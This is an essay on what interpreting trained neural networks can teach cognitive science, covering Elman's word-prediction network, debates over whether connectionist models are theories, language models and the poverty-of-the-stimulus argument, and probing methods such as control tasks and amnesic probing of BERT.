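# What looking inside a neural network can teach cognitive science, and what counts as explaining the network

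## Trained networks, internal representations and two things to explain

Cognitive science is the study of how minds perceive, remember, reason and use language. One of its methods is to train an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, on a task that people also perform, and then compare the network with people. This approach is called connectionism and became prominent in the 1980s. The researcher picks the task and the wiring, but the training procedure sets the strengths of the connections, and a table of those strengths explains very little about how the network works. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network's internal parts represent and compute. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed for more than thirty years about what such study adds to cognitive science and what would count as explaining the network.

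A network that the psycholinguist Jeffrey Elman published in 1990 is a good first example because it is small and Elman looked inside it. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) traces several techniques still in use back to his work.

### Units, weights and training

Each unit in a network holds a number, its activation, often between 0 and 1. Each connection between units has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit excites or inhibits another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the usual rule, in which the influence of unit i on unit u is the activation of i times the weight of the connection between them. Unit u adds up the influences it receives. If two units with activations of 1 and 0.5 feed it through weights of 0.4 and −0.2, the total is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. An activation function, commonly an S-shaped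 curve, then turns that total into u's activation.

Units come in layers. The researcher sets the input units and reads the answer from the output units. Hidden units lie between the two, and some tasks are impossible without them. The standard example is exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network with only input and output units cannot compute XOR, whatever its weights.

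The activations of a layer at one moment, listed in a fixed order, form an activation vector. Two units with activations of 0.2 and 0.7 give a point on a plane, and 150 units give a point in a 150-dimensional space. A computer can measure distances in that space, and the layer responds similarly to two inputs that produce nearby points. An internal representation, in Elman's loose sense, is a pattern of activations over the hidden units.

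Training starts from random weights. The network receives an input, a program compares its output with the desired output, and every weight shifts a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a connection into an output unit the rule is

change in weight = learning rate × (desired activation of u − actual activation of u) × activation of i

If u should have been at 1 but reached only 0.6, with i at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.04. If i was at 0, the weight doesn't change. Hidden units have no desired activation, so the rule needs an extension, back-propagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986. It calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the output error and adjusts the weights leading into that unit accordingly, without anyone specifying what the unit should stand for.

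### Elman's network

A plain layered network that receives words one at a time has no memory of the previous word. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) provided this memory by adding a layer of context units, which hold a copy of the hidden layer's activations from the previous step. The hidden units therefore receive both the current word and their own previous state, which carries traces of earlier words.

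In the relevant simulation, a program generated 10,000 two- or three-word sentences from a vocabulary of 29 words, using templates such as "human noun, eating verb, food noun". The sentences included "woman smash plate" and "girl eat bread". Elman joined them into a single stream of about 27,000 words, with no marks between sentences. He coded each word as 31 digits, with a 1 in a position unique to that word and 0s everywhere else (two positions were spare). The code for "cat" was therefore no more like the code for "dog" than it was like the code for "smash". The network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units, 150 context units and 31 output units, giving it nearly 32,000 adjustable weights if every unit in each layer connects to every unit in the next. Elman trained it to predict the next word at each step, running through the stream six times.

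Several foods can follow "girl eat", so no system could reliably predict the next word. The network's raw error was 0.88, hardly better than the 1.0 it would have scored by keeping all its outputs at zero. Elman therefore compared its outputs with the frequencies at which each word followed the same opening in the corpus. By this measure, the network had approximately learned the probability of each possible next word. The error was 0.053, and the average cosine between outputs and frequencies was 0.916, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way.

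Elman then asked whether the network did the task by memorising the sequence or by learning something general about kinds of words. He froze the weights, ran the sequence through the network again and saved the hidden activation vector at every word. He averaged the vectors across all occurrences of each of the 29 words, then applied hierarchical clustering to the averages. This procedure joins the closest items first, then the closest groups, until all the items form a single tree.

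The tree's main split was between verbs and nouns. The verbs divided according to whether they always, sometimes or never took a direct object. The nouns divided into animates and inanimates, and within these groups humans were separate from animals, and food from breakable things. The training included no labels for these categories, and the coding of the words carried no information about them. The network had only the patterns of which words occurred together.

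Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that a hidden pattern depends heavily on the words just before it, and that words of one category tend to follow similar words. Their averaged patterns could therefore be alike even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman (1990) followed Plate's suggested check and clustered all the individual occurrences without averaging. He reported that the tree kept its shape, with each word's occurrences together on that word's own branch. This is reassuring, though running the same clustering on an untrained network would have tested Plate's concern more directly.

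Elman also tested the network with an invented word, "zog", to which he assigned one of the spare codes. With the weights still frozen, he put "zog" wherever "man" could occur in 10,000 new sentences and clustered again. "Zog" took the position in the clustering that "man" had held. Training had never altered the weights leading out of zog's input unit, because that unit had always been at 0, so the word's position must have come from the preceding words, by way of the context units. As Elman noted, each hidden pattern in this network represents a word in a context, never a word by itself.

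### The network and the people

One might now want to explain how this network predicts the next word. One might also want to explain how people handle the same material, such as what a listener expects after "the girl will eat", or how a child comes to treat "cat" and "dog" as the same sort of word. The two are easy to confuse, partly because we use the same terms (noun, context, expectation) for both. Elman himself moves between them. The zog result led him to remark that real learners might use word order to guess the meanings of new words, and he noted that his network, like people in some experiments, was better at anticipating classes of words than individual ones. But he also insisted on the difference when he wrote that nobody should take a companion simulation, which predicted letters, as a model of how children acquire words, because prediction is not a learner's main goal and children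 also have the situation in which the words are spoken. James McClelland, another connectionist, told him that his network's task was like trying to learn a language by listening to the radio.

We can explain a network without learning anything about people, and experiments on people may have no bearing on the explanation. The smallest network in Elman's paper has one input unit, two hidden units with their two context units, and one output unit. It received a stream of 0s and 1s in which every third digit was the XOR of the two before it, and after training its error dropped at every third digit. One hidden unit was highly active when the recent digits were the same, and the other when they alternated. This largely explains how the network predicts the XOR. Two equal digits have an XOR of 0 and two different digits an XOR of 1, so the output only has to depend on which hidden unit is active.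 It also helps explain why the network predicted the XOR of the last two digits at every position, even where the next digit was random. On this description, neither hidden unit represents the current position within each group of three digits.

Conversely, a finding about how people understand language need not depend on a recurrent network. Altmann and Kamide (1999), in *Incremental interpretation at verbs*, showed 24 students drawings such as a boy sitting among a cake, a toy train, a toy car and a balloon, and tracked their eyes while a voice said either "the boy will eat the cake" or "the boy will move the cake". The cake was the only thing in the picture that one could eat. The first eye movement towards it began on average 85 milliseconds before the word "cake" when the verb was "eat", but 127 milliseconds after the word had started when the verb was "move". These students were also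 judging whether the sentence could apply to the picture, which might have encouraged them to guess ahead, so a second group of 24 only looked and listened. Their eyes moved later, on average after the noun had begun in both conditions, but they still looked at the cake before hearing its name on 32 per cent of "eat" trials, compared with 18 per cent of "move" trials. So listeners use a verb to narrow down what is coming, though the experiment leaves open whether their expectations come from the statistics of word sequences, from knowledge of what boys eat, or from both.

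In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose five principles for arguing from interpretability results to mechanisms, and they give the two aims separate names. Within-model discovery means finding out how a network represents information and produces its behaviour. Beyond-model discovery means using the network to learn about something else, the target, which in cognitive science is usually the human mind or brain. They hold that a mechanism found in a model is at first only a source of hypotheses about the target, since the model may have found a different way of fitting the same data, and that these hypotheses have to be tested against evidence from outside the model. Modellers of human cognition had reached a similar view earlier. In *The Place of Modeling in Cognitive Science*, McClelland (2009) treats models as tools for working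 out what an idea implies, and warns that a good fit to the data never justifies declaring a model the true explanation.

### Three levels of description

"How does it do that?" is ambiguous even when asked about a single system. The vision scientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which we have to understand any device that processes information, using a cash register as his example. The computational level describes what the register computes and why. It adds, and addition is right for the job because we expect that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the goods doesn't change the total. The level of representation and algorithm describes how it adds, for instance by using decimal digits, starting from the right and carrying. The level of implementation describes the wheels or transistors that carry out the algorithm. A child adding on paper may use the same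 algorithm as the register, with a quite different physical implementation.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, so success at a task leaves open how the system performs it. Marr and Tomaso Poggio, for example, devised two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes, both based on the same computational theory. Experiments on human perception suggested that the brain uses something like the second rather than the first. Marr also complained that researchers in artificial intelligence had for too long accepted a program that performed a task as a theory of the task.

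Elman's network fits this scheme slightly oddly. At the top level, he knew that it computed the approximate odds on the next word, because he had set the task and measured the result. At the bottom level, he had every weight, and the physical device was an ordinary computer. He lacked the middle level, where the clustering belongs. The clustering concerns what the hidden patterns represent more than the steps that lead from them to a prediction. One reason to prefer this level to a list of weights is that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks that start from different random weights often end up dividing their hidden space in similar ways, although the individual weights differ.

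Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, rebuilt Elman's simulation. When they averaged the hidden patterns by current word, as Elman had, they got a messier tree than his, with nouns and verbs poorly separated. Averaging by the word to be predicted gave much cleaner categories. They then calculated, without a network, how likely each word in the corpus was to be followed by every other word. Clustering those probabilities gave a tree very similar to the one they had got from their network by averaging by current word. *A Faster Structured-Tag Word-Classification Method* describes another method that uses no neural network, a clustering algorithm by McMahon. On 10,000 sentences from Elman's grammar, it sorted the words better than Elman's network had, though it failed to put "sandwich" with "bread" and "cookie".

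Anyone with the corpus could therefore have found the categories in the word counts. Elman already knew that his network predicted well when he looked at the hidden units, and he found that their patterns fell into groups a linguist would recognise. What did looking inside the network add to knowing that it succeeded?

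## What a network shows by solving a task

Elman's success in training a network to predict words, considered separately from what he found in the hidden units, is a demonstration. A demonstration shows that a certain kind of system can do a certain task, without explaining how. The kind is defined by what the researcher knows without looking inside the system, which for a trained network is the wiring, the training procedure and the training data.

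Stafford (2009), in *What use are computational models of cognitive processes?*, compares running a model to doing the sum 1 + 2 = 3, where 3 is the phenomenon, 1 and 2 are the proposed ingredients, and the plus sign is a known causal law. The sum shows that the ingredients are sufficient for the phenomenon, but not that they actually produced it, since 4 − 1 is also 3. How much we learn depends on what people believed beforehand. If everyone had thought the ingredients too weak, the sum makes the hypothesis a good deal more likely.

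The sum also shows that 1 and 2 make only 3, so if the phenomenon turns out to be 4, an ingredient is missing. Trained networks rarely give such a clear negative result, because a network that fails might have succeeded with more hidden units or longer training. As McClelland remembers it, Rumelhart first tried back-propagation on XOR on a slow desktop computer, saw no solution after several hours and concluded that the algorithm didn't work. About a year later he left it running overnight on a faster machine, and by morning it had solved the problem.

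### McCloskey's argument

By 1991 connectionists had networks that turned printed words into pronunciations and matched some of the patterns in how quickly and accurately people read aloud. The psychologist Michael McCloskey argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that such networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they can help in developing theories. In outline, the argument has four steps:

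1. A theory of reading has to state which properties of the reading system produce the behaviour we observe.
2. A trained network can reproduce the behaviour although its builder cannot say which of its properties are responsible. The candidates include the number of units, the learning algorithm, the activation function and the coding of the words, and builders choose many of these for convenience.
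3. The network is therefore not a theory of reading. It is one more system that reads, and it needs explaining too.
4. Nor is it a simulation of a theory. If the builder cannot say which properties matter, nobody can tell whether the match with human data is due to the builder's theory or to something the theory never mentioned.

Stafford also worries, again following McCloskey, that a network's match to the data tells us little if the modeller could have built a network to match any pattern. Forster, in *Computational modeling and elementary process analysis in visual word recognition*, drew a similar conclusion about networks that recognise words. He argued that a simulation is not equivalent to an explanation, and asked for a detailed theory of how the network performs its task to go with it.

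McCloskey proposed treating a network as biologists treat a laboratory animal. *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science* (Green, 2001) gives the fullest account of this proposal. Researchers experiment on rats because they cannot do the same experiments on people, and then generalise from rats to people. They can experiment even more freely on a network, and its builder knows its exact structure, which nobody knows for a human brain. Green objects that we generalise from rats to people because the two share much of their physiology and evolutionary history, and that we have no comparable reason, at the outset, to expect a network to resemble a person.

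He also objects that running a network isn't an experiment, because the program could not have given any other output. Looking at the output, on his view, is like looking at the answer after a mathematician has worked it out. This objection seems weaker to me than the one about rats, and Stafford has a good answer to it. Someone who calculates the size of the earth from the length of a shadow has learned something new, even though the answer was already implicit in the measurements. The objection about rats leaves the proposal intact as a way of studying networks, but it means that applying the results to people requires a separate argument.

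### Where the theory is

Mark Seidenberg, who had built one of the word-reading networks with McClelland, replied to McCloskey in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993). He agreed that a network can be used just to implement an existing theory, much like a statistical tool. But he thought connectionism also supplies a small set of general principles that apply across many tasks, and that theories built from them are explanatory, whereas a theory made to fit one set of findings is only descriptive. For reading, according to Goldsmith's *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* (1998), the theory includes the claims that people have no separate store of whole words and that a single process handles regular words, irregular words and nonwords.

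Seidenberg therefore denies that a theory has to account for the particular network. In his view, the network shows what the general principles lead to when applied to reading. I think this answers only part of the complaint. Networks that read badly follow the same principles, so someone still has to find out whether this one reads well because of the principles or because of how the words were coded.

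Green (1998), in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, reopened the dispute with a sharper version of the challenge. In a traditional theory, each unobservable entity has a specific function. A symbolic model of grammar contains a rule for attaching nouns because, without it, nouns would not get attached to noun phrases. Green thinks there is no particular reason why a network contains unit 123, and that the network would probably do as well without it. A network with 326 units that predicts human behaviour doesn't confirm that human cognition involves 326 of anything.

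Green imagines a historian who trains a network on the economy, morale and political ideas that preceded several uprisings. The network has 72 uninterpreted units between input and output, and it gives the right outcome every time. According to Green, the historian has learned very little about revolutions, and would learn more only by interpreting what goes on inside the simulation. He thought networks could become theories of cognition only if researchers took the units literally as neurons. Connectionists were reluctant to do so, partly because a typical unit excites some of its neighbours and inhibits others, which few neurons in the mammalian brain do.

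The replies disagree with Green in different places:

- Grainger and Jacobs (1998), in *Localist Connectionism Fits the Bill*, deny that networks in general are opaque. In a localist network every unit stands for something definite, such as a letter or a word, so each unit has a job in Green's sense. The price is that the modeller has usually decided in advance what the units stand for, which leaves less to discover by looking inside.
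- French and Cleeremans (1999) deny that the details are bound to stay optional. Modellers first have to say at what level a model applies, and its size, wiring and learning rule will then follow as they add more detailed constraints.
- Jonathan Opie, whom Green quotes, denies that every part of a model must correspond to something real. Physicists use frictionless surfaces, after all. Green's answer is that some parts still have to correspond, and that connectionists had not said which.
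- Goldsmith denies that units and connections are the terms of the theory in the first place. Scientists put forward theories, in articles, and models help them to do so.

Goldsmith supports his reply with a case in which the builders did find out which properties mattered. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, make errors of meaning as well as errors based on how words look. Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice had produced a similar mixture of errors by damaging a trained network. David Plaut and Shallice (1993) then varied the definition of the task, the number and layout of the units, the training procedure and the way of evaluating the results. The mixture of errors survived nearly all these changes. In all the versions, the units had learned to settle into stable patterns, one for each word meaning. These patterns are called attractors because the network's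 activity moves towards them from nearby starting points.

Plaut and Shallice answered McCloskey's complaint by doing what he had proposed. They treated the networks as experimental subjects and explained which property produced the errors. Their study also shows that his premise about builders is true of a network that someone has only trained and tested, but that further work on the network can make it false.

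### Refuting a claim of necessity

A network can refute the claim that Y is necessary for X even if nobody understands how the network works. The claim means that no system has X without Y, so a single counterexample refutes it, whether or not that system works as people do.

Models that are not trained networks can do this too. Psychologists following Saul Sternberg had reasoned that if two changes to a task each slow people down and the delays add up, the mind must work in separate stages, each finishing before the next begins. McClelland describes a model he published in 1979 in which every stage passes activation on continuously. Changing the speeds of two stages still produced delays that generally added up, so additive delays do not imply that one stage finishes before the next begins.

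Max Coltheart had claimed that no single procedure could correctly read aloud both made-up words such as "zint" and irregular words such as "pint". A reader needs general rules to pronounce "zint", which nobody has memorized, but the same rules would make "pint" rhyme with "mint". He therefore argued that people must have two routes from print to speech. Plaut and McClelland (1993) trained a network that, they said, read both kinds of word correctly by a single procedure. Coltheart responds in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology* that if they are right, his claim of impossibility no longer holds. Both theories could then explain how people read both kinds of word, and experiments on readers would have to decide between them.

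The network may still have more than one procedure, because training could have divided its single layer of hidden units between irregular words and general rules. Coltheart distinguishes the network architecture, which the builders choose, from the functional architecture, which develops during training and is much harder to find out. Plaut and McClelland looked for hidden units that served only the irregular words and found no evidence of any. Coltheart was not fully satisfied, because the network had only 100 hidden units for about 700 irregular training words, too few for each word to have its own. Training might have organised a larger network differently.

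So a demonstration may depend on looking inside the network. If Y is something the builder supplies or leaves out, such as grammar rules written into the program, we know that it was absent at the start. But if training might have produced Y, we have to inspect the trained network before counting it as a counterexample.

### How-possibly explanations and Schelling's neighbourhoods

Philosophers of science distinguish between a how-possibly explanation, which describes a way a phenomenon could come about, and a how-actually explanation, which identifies the mechanism that actually produces it. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, apply this distinction to large language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. They argue that these models have value for linguistics even as minimal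 models, the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff's term for models that nobody claims resemble the real system in any way.

Their main example is a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Two kinds of counter sit on a grid, and a counter moves if less than some modest share of its neighbours, such as a third, are of its own kind. A counter with eight neighbours therefore stays if three are of its own kind and five are not. When a counter moves, its old neighbours of the same kind each have one fewer like neighbour, and some may then fall below the threshold and move too. Over many moves the grid can separate into blocks of one kind, although the rule allows counters to stay in mixed neighbourhoods.

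Schelling's model undermined the common belief that residential segregation must result from strong racist preferences or systematic discrimination, even though he made no attempt to show that the grid resembled a real city. It did not show what had caused segregation in any actual city. Grüne-Yanoff describes learning from such a model as "a justified change in confidence in certain hypotheses about the world", specifically hypotheses about what is necessary or impossible.

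According to Suzuki and Sugawara, a minimal model can change our confidence only if its scenario is credible, like that of a realistic novel. People who know the field must find it coherent and plausible given what else they know. Suzuki and Sugawara suggest that a language model's result becomes more credible when models with different designs and training data all behave the same way.

Their account gives little attention to a difference between Schelling's model and a language model. We can follow Schelling's counters move by move and see why the blocks form, so the model explains how segregation could come about. With a language model, we know how it was possible to learn the grammar, by predicting words in a certain body of text, but we don't yet know how the trained network processes a sentence. Its success is therefore a coarse how-possibly explanation of learning, but only a demonstration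 that a network can use language.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Claims of necessity are common in linguistics, especially in the tradition of Noam Chomsky. According to the best known, the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, children must have strong innate biases specific to language, because no learner without them could acquire the complex grammar children come to know from the speech they hear. For example, an English-speaking child can turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front, and doesn't say "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Yet the speech that children hear is finite and incomplete, and fits many incorrect rules as well as the correct one.

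A language model can test the claim that no learner could pick up a given grammatical pattern without built-in grammatical biases. If a network without those biases learns the pattern from text, they are not strictly necessary. The network doesn't have to resemble a child to show this, and because it has learned from real sentences, its scenario depends less on our sense of what is plausible than Schelling's does. But the conclusion is narrow, because children might still have innate biases and rely on them. Many linguists would also make the more cautious claim that no learner with a child's input could manage without such biases. Refuting that claim requires a network whose training resembles a child's experience in the respects that matter.

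The evidence on whether language models have learned the relevant grammar is mixed. Suzuki and Sugawara report that Ziv and colleagues (2025) found many models poor at several intricate constructions. One of them is the parasitic gap, as in "which paper did you file without reading?", where "which paper" is the object of both verbs. Johnsen (2025), on the other hand, found that models could judge both parasitic gaps and questions like the one about the dog, and concluded that prediction alone can teach grammatical structure. Johnsen used instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to make them follow requests, so they are not the cleanest test of what prediction alone can teach. The poor results do not vindicate innate biases either, for the reason that Rumelhart's slow computer illustrates. (A later section takes up what researchers have found inside models that process such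 sentences.)

### Irrelevant, a replacement, or a tool

Linguists and psychologists have drawn three conclusions from the success of language models. Some hold that the models are irrelevant to the study of human language. Their most durable argument, which Suzuki and Sugawara take from Kodner and colleagues (2023), is that a model can predict something accurately without explaining it. Ptolemy's astronomy accurately predicted the positions of the planets by adding circles to circles, but it did not explain why planets move. Unlike complaints about what current models get wrong, this argument would still apply if the predictions became perfect.

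Others think language models should replace traditional theories. Piantadosi (2024) argues that the models have acquired syntax by prediction alone, without explicit rules or an innate grammar. Ambridge and Blything (2024) add that the models predict people's judgements about which verbs fit which sentence patterns better than existing theories do. The strongest argument for this view is that language may resemble a financial market or an ant colony, where the behaviour comes from many interactions. If so, the short, readable theory that some linguists insist on doesn't exist.

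A third group treats the models as tools. Millière (2024) points out that researchers can control what a model learns from and intervene on its workings. Nobody can choose every sentence a child hears or alter a child's mental processes halfway through a sentence. Futrell and Mahowald (2025) regard the models as a proof of concept for theories that treat grammatical knowledge as a matter of degree and probability.

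Suzuki and Sugawara think that the first two camps make the same mistake. Those who call the models irrelevant dismiss anything less than a how-actually explanation, while those who want to replace linguistic theory mistake a how-possibly explanation for a how-actually one. In *How Can Deep Neural Networks Inform Theory in Psychological Science?*, McGrath and colleagues (2024) identify a different shared mistake, the assumption that nobody can describe the inner workings of these networks in psychological terms. Enthusiasts conclude from it that psychological terms are obsolete, and sceptics conclude that the networks are irrelevant. The paper reviews work that McGrath and colleagues think shows such descriptions are possible.

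If they are right, the comparison with Ptolemy is weaker, because we would have an account of the network as well as predictions. We would still need to find out whether people work in the same way. Suzuki and Sugawara argue that current language models do not meet the conditions for a how-actually explanation of human language (a later section covers those conditions). They place models on a continuum between the two kinds of explanation, and count training on child-sized amounts of text as a move towards the how-actually end. I doubt that the continuum helps here. Such training is useful because it makes a model a better counterexample to claims about children, but we learn nothing more from it about the mechanism inside either the model or the child.

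### More text than a child hears

Children acquire their native language from fewer than 100 million words by the age of about 13, according to figures that Suzuki and Sugawara cite. A model trained on a trillion words has had at least 10,000 times as many. If the model lacks innate grammatical biases, its success shows that enough text can make up for their absence. This does not refute the cautious version of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which is about how little language children hear.

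The BabyLM Challenge is a competition for models trained on 100 million words or fewer. On tests of grammar and language understanding, the best entries scored close to humans and to models trained on trillions of words, such as Llama 2. These results are much stronger evidence against the cautious version than any from a standard language model. But many of the top entries went through their text hundreds or thousands of times, whereas children don't hear all the speech of their childhood repeated that way. A thousand passes through 100 million words amounts to 100 billion words of training.

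How much this matters depends on which claim we are testing. Repetition adds no new sentences, so the BabyLM results count against the claim that a child's input contains too little information to learn the grammar, but not against the claim that a child couldn't extract that information in the time available. The tests also cover grammar in general, so a model can score well overall and still fail on the rare constructions that the argument relies on.

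### Languages that no human could learn

Linguists call a language impossible if its rules are of a kind that no human language has and that people seem unable to acquire in the normal way. An example is a rule that "not" must be the fourth word of a sentence, whatever the sentence's structure. Some critics of language models cite Moro and colleagues (2023) for the claim that the models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, whereas children learn only the real ones easily. The claim about children has to rest on indirect evidence, because nobody can raise a child on an impossible language.

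Experiments on the models have had conflicting results. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained small models on English and on altered versions of it, such as English with the words shuffled, and the models learned ordinary English more efficiently. Suzuki and Sugawara report that Ziv and colleagues found that language models often learn patterns unknown in any human language more readily than natural ones. An unknown pattern need not be an impossible one, since it may be missing from the world's languages by historical accident. So "just as easily" is too strong as a general claim, and it is unsettled whether the models share anything like the human preference.

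A network that learned human and impossible languages equally well would be a poor model of human learners, and it could not explain why human languages have the rules they have. But its equal success would be evidence that it had no innate bias towards human-like grammar. That would make it a better counterexample to the claim that learning English requires such a bias than a network that learned English easily and the impossible languages less well. The second network would look more human, but its design might contain a bias that plays part of the role Chomsky's tradition assigns to innate grammar. To find out, researchers would have to vary the design and examine what the network had learned.

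## Information a network contains and information it uses

Researchers usually study what a network has learned by searching its activations for a property that already has a name, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a sentence is in the past tense. They often find it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, use an analogy to explain why finding a property does not show that the network represents it. If someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond, an observer with a good enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples, but this is no evidence that the pond represents the word.

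### Probing and control tasks

The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that takes a vector of activations and gives a label. Probing has four steps:

1. Freeze the network's weights, run text through it and record the activation vector at each word.
2. Label every vector with the property of interest, such as "noun" or "verb".
3. Train the probe on some of the labelled vectors, leaving the network itself unchanged.
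4. Test the probe on the rest.

For each label, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the label with the highest total. More powerful probes have their own hidden layer. If a probe does much better than guessing on the test vectors, the activations carry information about the property in a form that this kind of probe can extract.

Suppose we train a probe to tell nouns from verbs using 800 vectors from Elman's hidden layer, then test it on another 200, and it gets 190 right. The vocabulary has 29 words, so the probe might have learned to recognise each word and memorised which ones are nouns. To check, we toss a coin for each word and give every occurrence of that word the same label, so every "cat" might be "heads" and every "dog" "tails". We train a fresh probe of the same kind on the same 800 vectors with these labels, and it gets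 180 of the 200 right. Evidently this kind of probe can memorise arbitrary facts about words almost as well as it can sort nouns from verbs.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced this check. The arbitrary labelling is a control task, and it gives a measure called selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

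In the example, selectivity is 95 − 90 = 5 percentage points. If the control probe had got only 110 right (55 per cent), selectivity would have been 40 points, and memorising would be a poor explanation of the probe's success.

Elman's input codes are an extreme case, because each word is represented by a single 1 and nothing in the code indicates its grammatical category. A linear probe could still sort the codes perfectly into nouns and verbs by learning one weight per word. It would do equally well with the coin-toss labels, so its selectivity would be zero.

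According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means that we cannot tell what the probe has exploited. The property may still be present. Elman's hidden layer would probably give a low value even if training had organised it entirely around nouns and verbs, because a linear probe in 150 dimensions can split 29 points into any two groups unless the points happen to line up in some special way. A better test for such a small vocabulary is to leave some words out of the probe's training data entirely, because the probe cannot memorise the labels of words it was not trained on.

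Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a language model from 2018. They probed its first layer for 45 parts of speech, and for the control they assigned each word one of the 45 labels at random. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. Reducing the hidden units to ten raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points.

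Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4. The higher accuracy may therefore not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe relied on this.

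*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a different kind of probe that scored 74.5 per cent on random part-of-speech labels. This made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success with random labels. The criticism seems right, since the labels depend on the word and the activations usually identify the word. Selectivity is therefore best understood as a check on one explanation for a probe's success, that it has memorised a list.

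Researchers still use control tasks this way, adapting them to whichever shortcut concerns them. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which of a language model's internal states will have the desired effect when copied into another run. States from early in the model's reasoning have that effect more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control.

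### Properties the task does not need

A selective probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the network needs it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) investigated this difference in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by building tasks in which a property could not help. Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. From a standard collection of nearly 393,000 training pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both sets of networks with new sentences in both tenses, testing the probes only on verbs that had not been used to train them.

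The probe identified tense correctly 82.8 per cent of the time from a recurrent network trained only on the past tense, and 82.9 per cent of the time from its counterpart trained on ordinary pairs. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. Results were similar when the probe identified whether the subject or the object of a sentence was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from outside the task. The networks started with word vectors that other researchers had trained on a large body of text, and those vectors carry information about tense. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, which is still above chance. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the rule they used to pick out past-tense sentences agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89 per cent of the time,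 so some present-tense sentences probably got into the training data.

A second experiment with artificial strings avoids the problem. The network received two strings of letters and had to classify whether both began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The experimenters inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings, after the first letter. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect its presence from the network's activations with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units kept less of this information. A likely reason is that training corrects wrong answers but does not discourage surplus information unless the network has limited capacity.

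### Removing a property to see what changes

Ravichander and colleagues had to design a task around each property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead tested properties in an already trained language model, BERT. Google released BERT in 2018 and had trained it to fill in missing words. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear probe for a property and deleted from the activations the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes on what was left until no linear probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. Since any deletion may do damage, they also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison.

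BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94 per cent before any deletion. All the figures below are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always giving the commonest label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
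| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's accuracy for a property does not track the property's importance for word prediction, because the rank correlation between the two was close to zero. This is weak evidence, because with only six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The raw accuracies are also hard to compare. Most words are not names, for example, so a probe that labels every word as not a name scores 86 per cent. If we subtract the score for always choosing the most common label from each probe's accuracy, the rank correlation with the loss in word prediction rises to about 0.77. The losses are not strictly comparable either, because removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 of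 BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random harmed word prediction nearly as much.

The phrase boundaries are better evidence against the claim that a network uses whatever a probe can find. Probes detected them easily, yet deleting them did no harm, and one clear case is enough to refute the claim. But BERT could see the word it had to predict in this test, so it mostly had to reproduce it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7 per cent before any deletions. Deleting the starts of phrases lowered it by 0.8 points and deleting the ends by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random deletions. The information therefore seems to have had some use, though a small one. They made these deletions just before the final prediction. Deletions in the middle layers did more damage, which suggests that BERT had already used some of the information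 by the time it reached the last layer.

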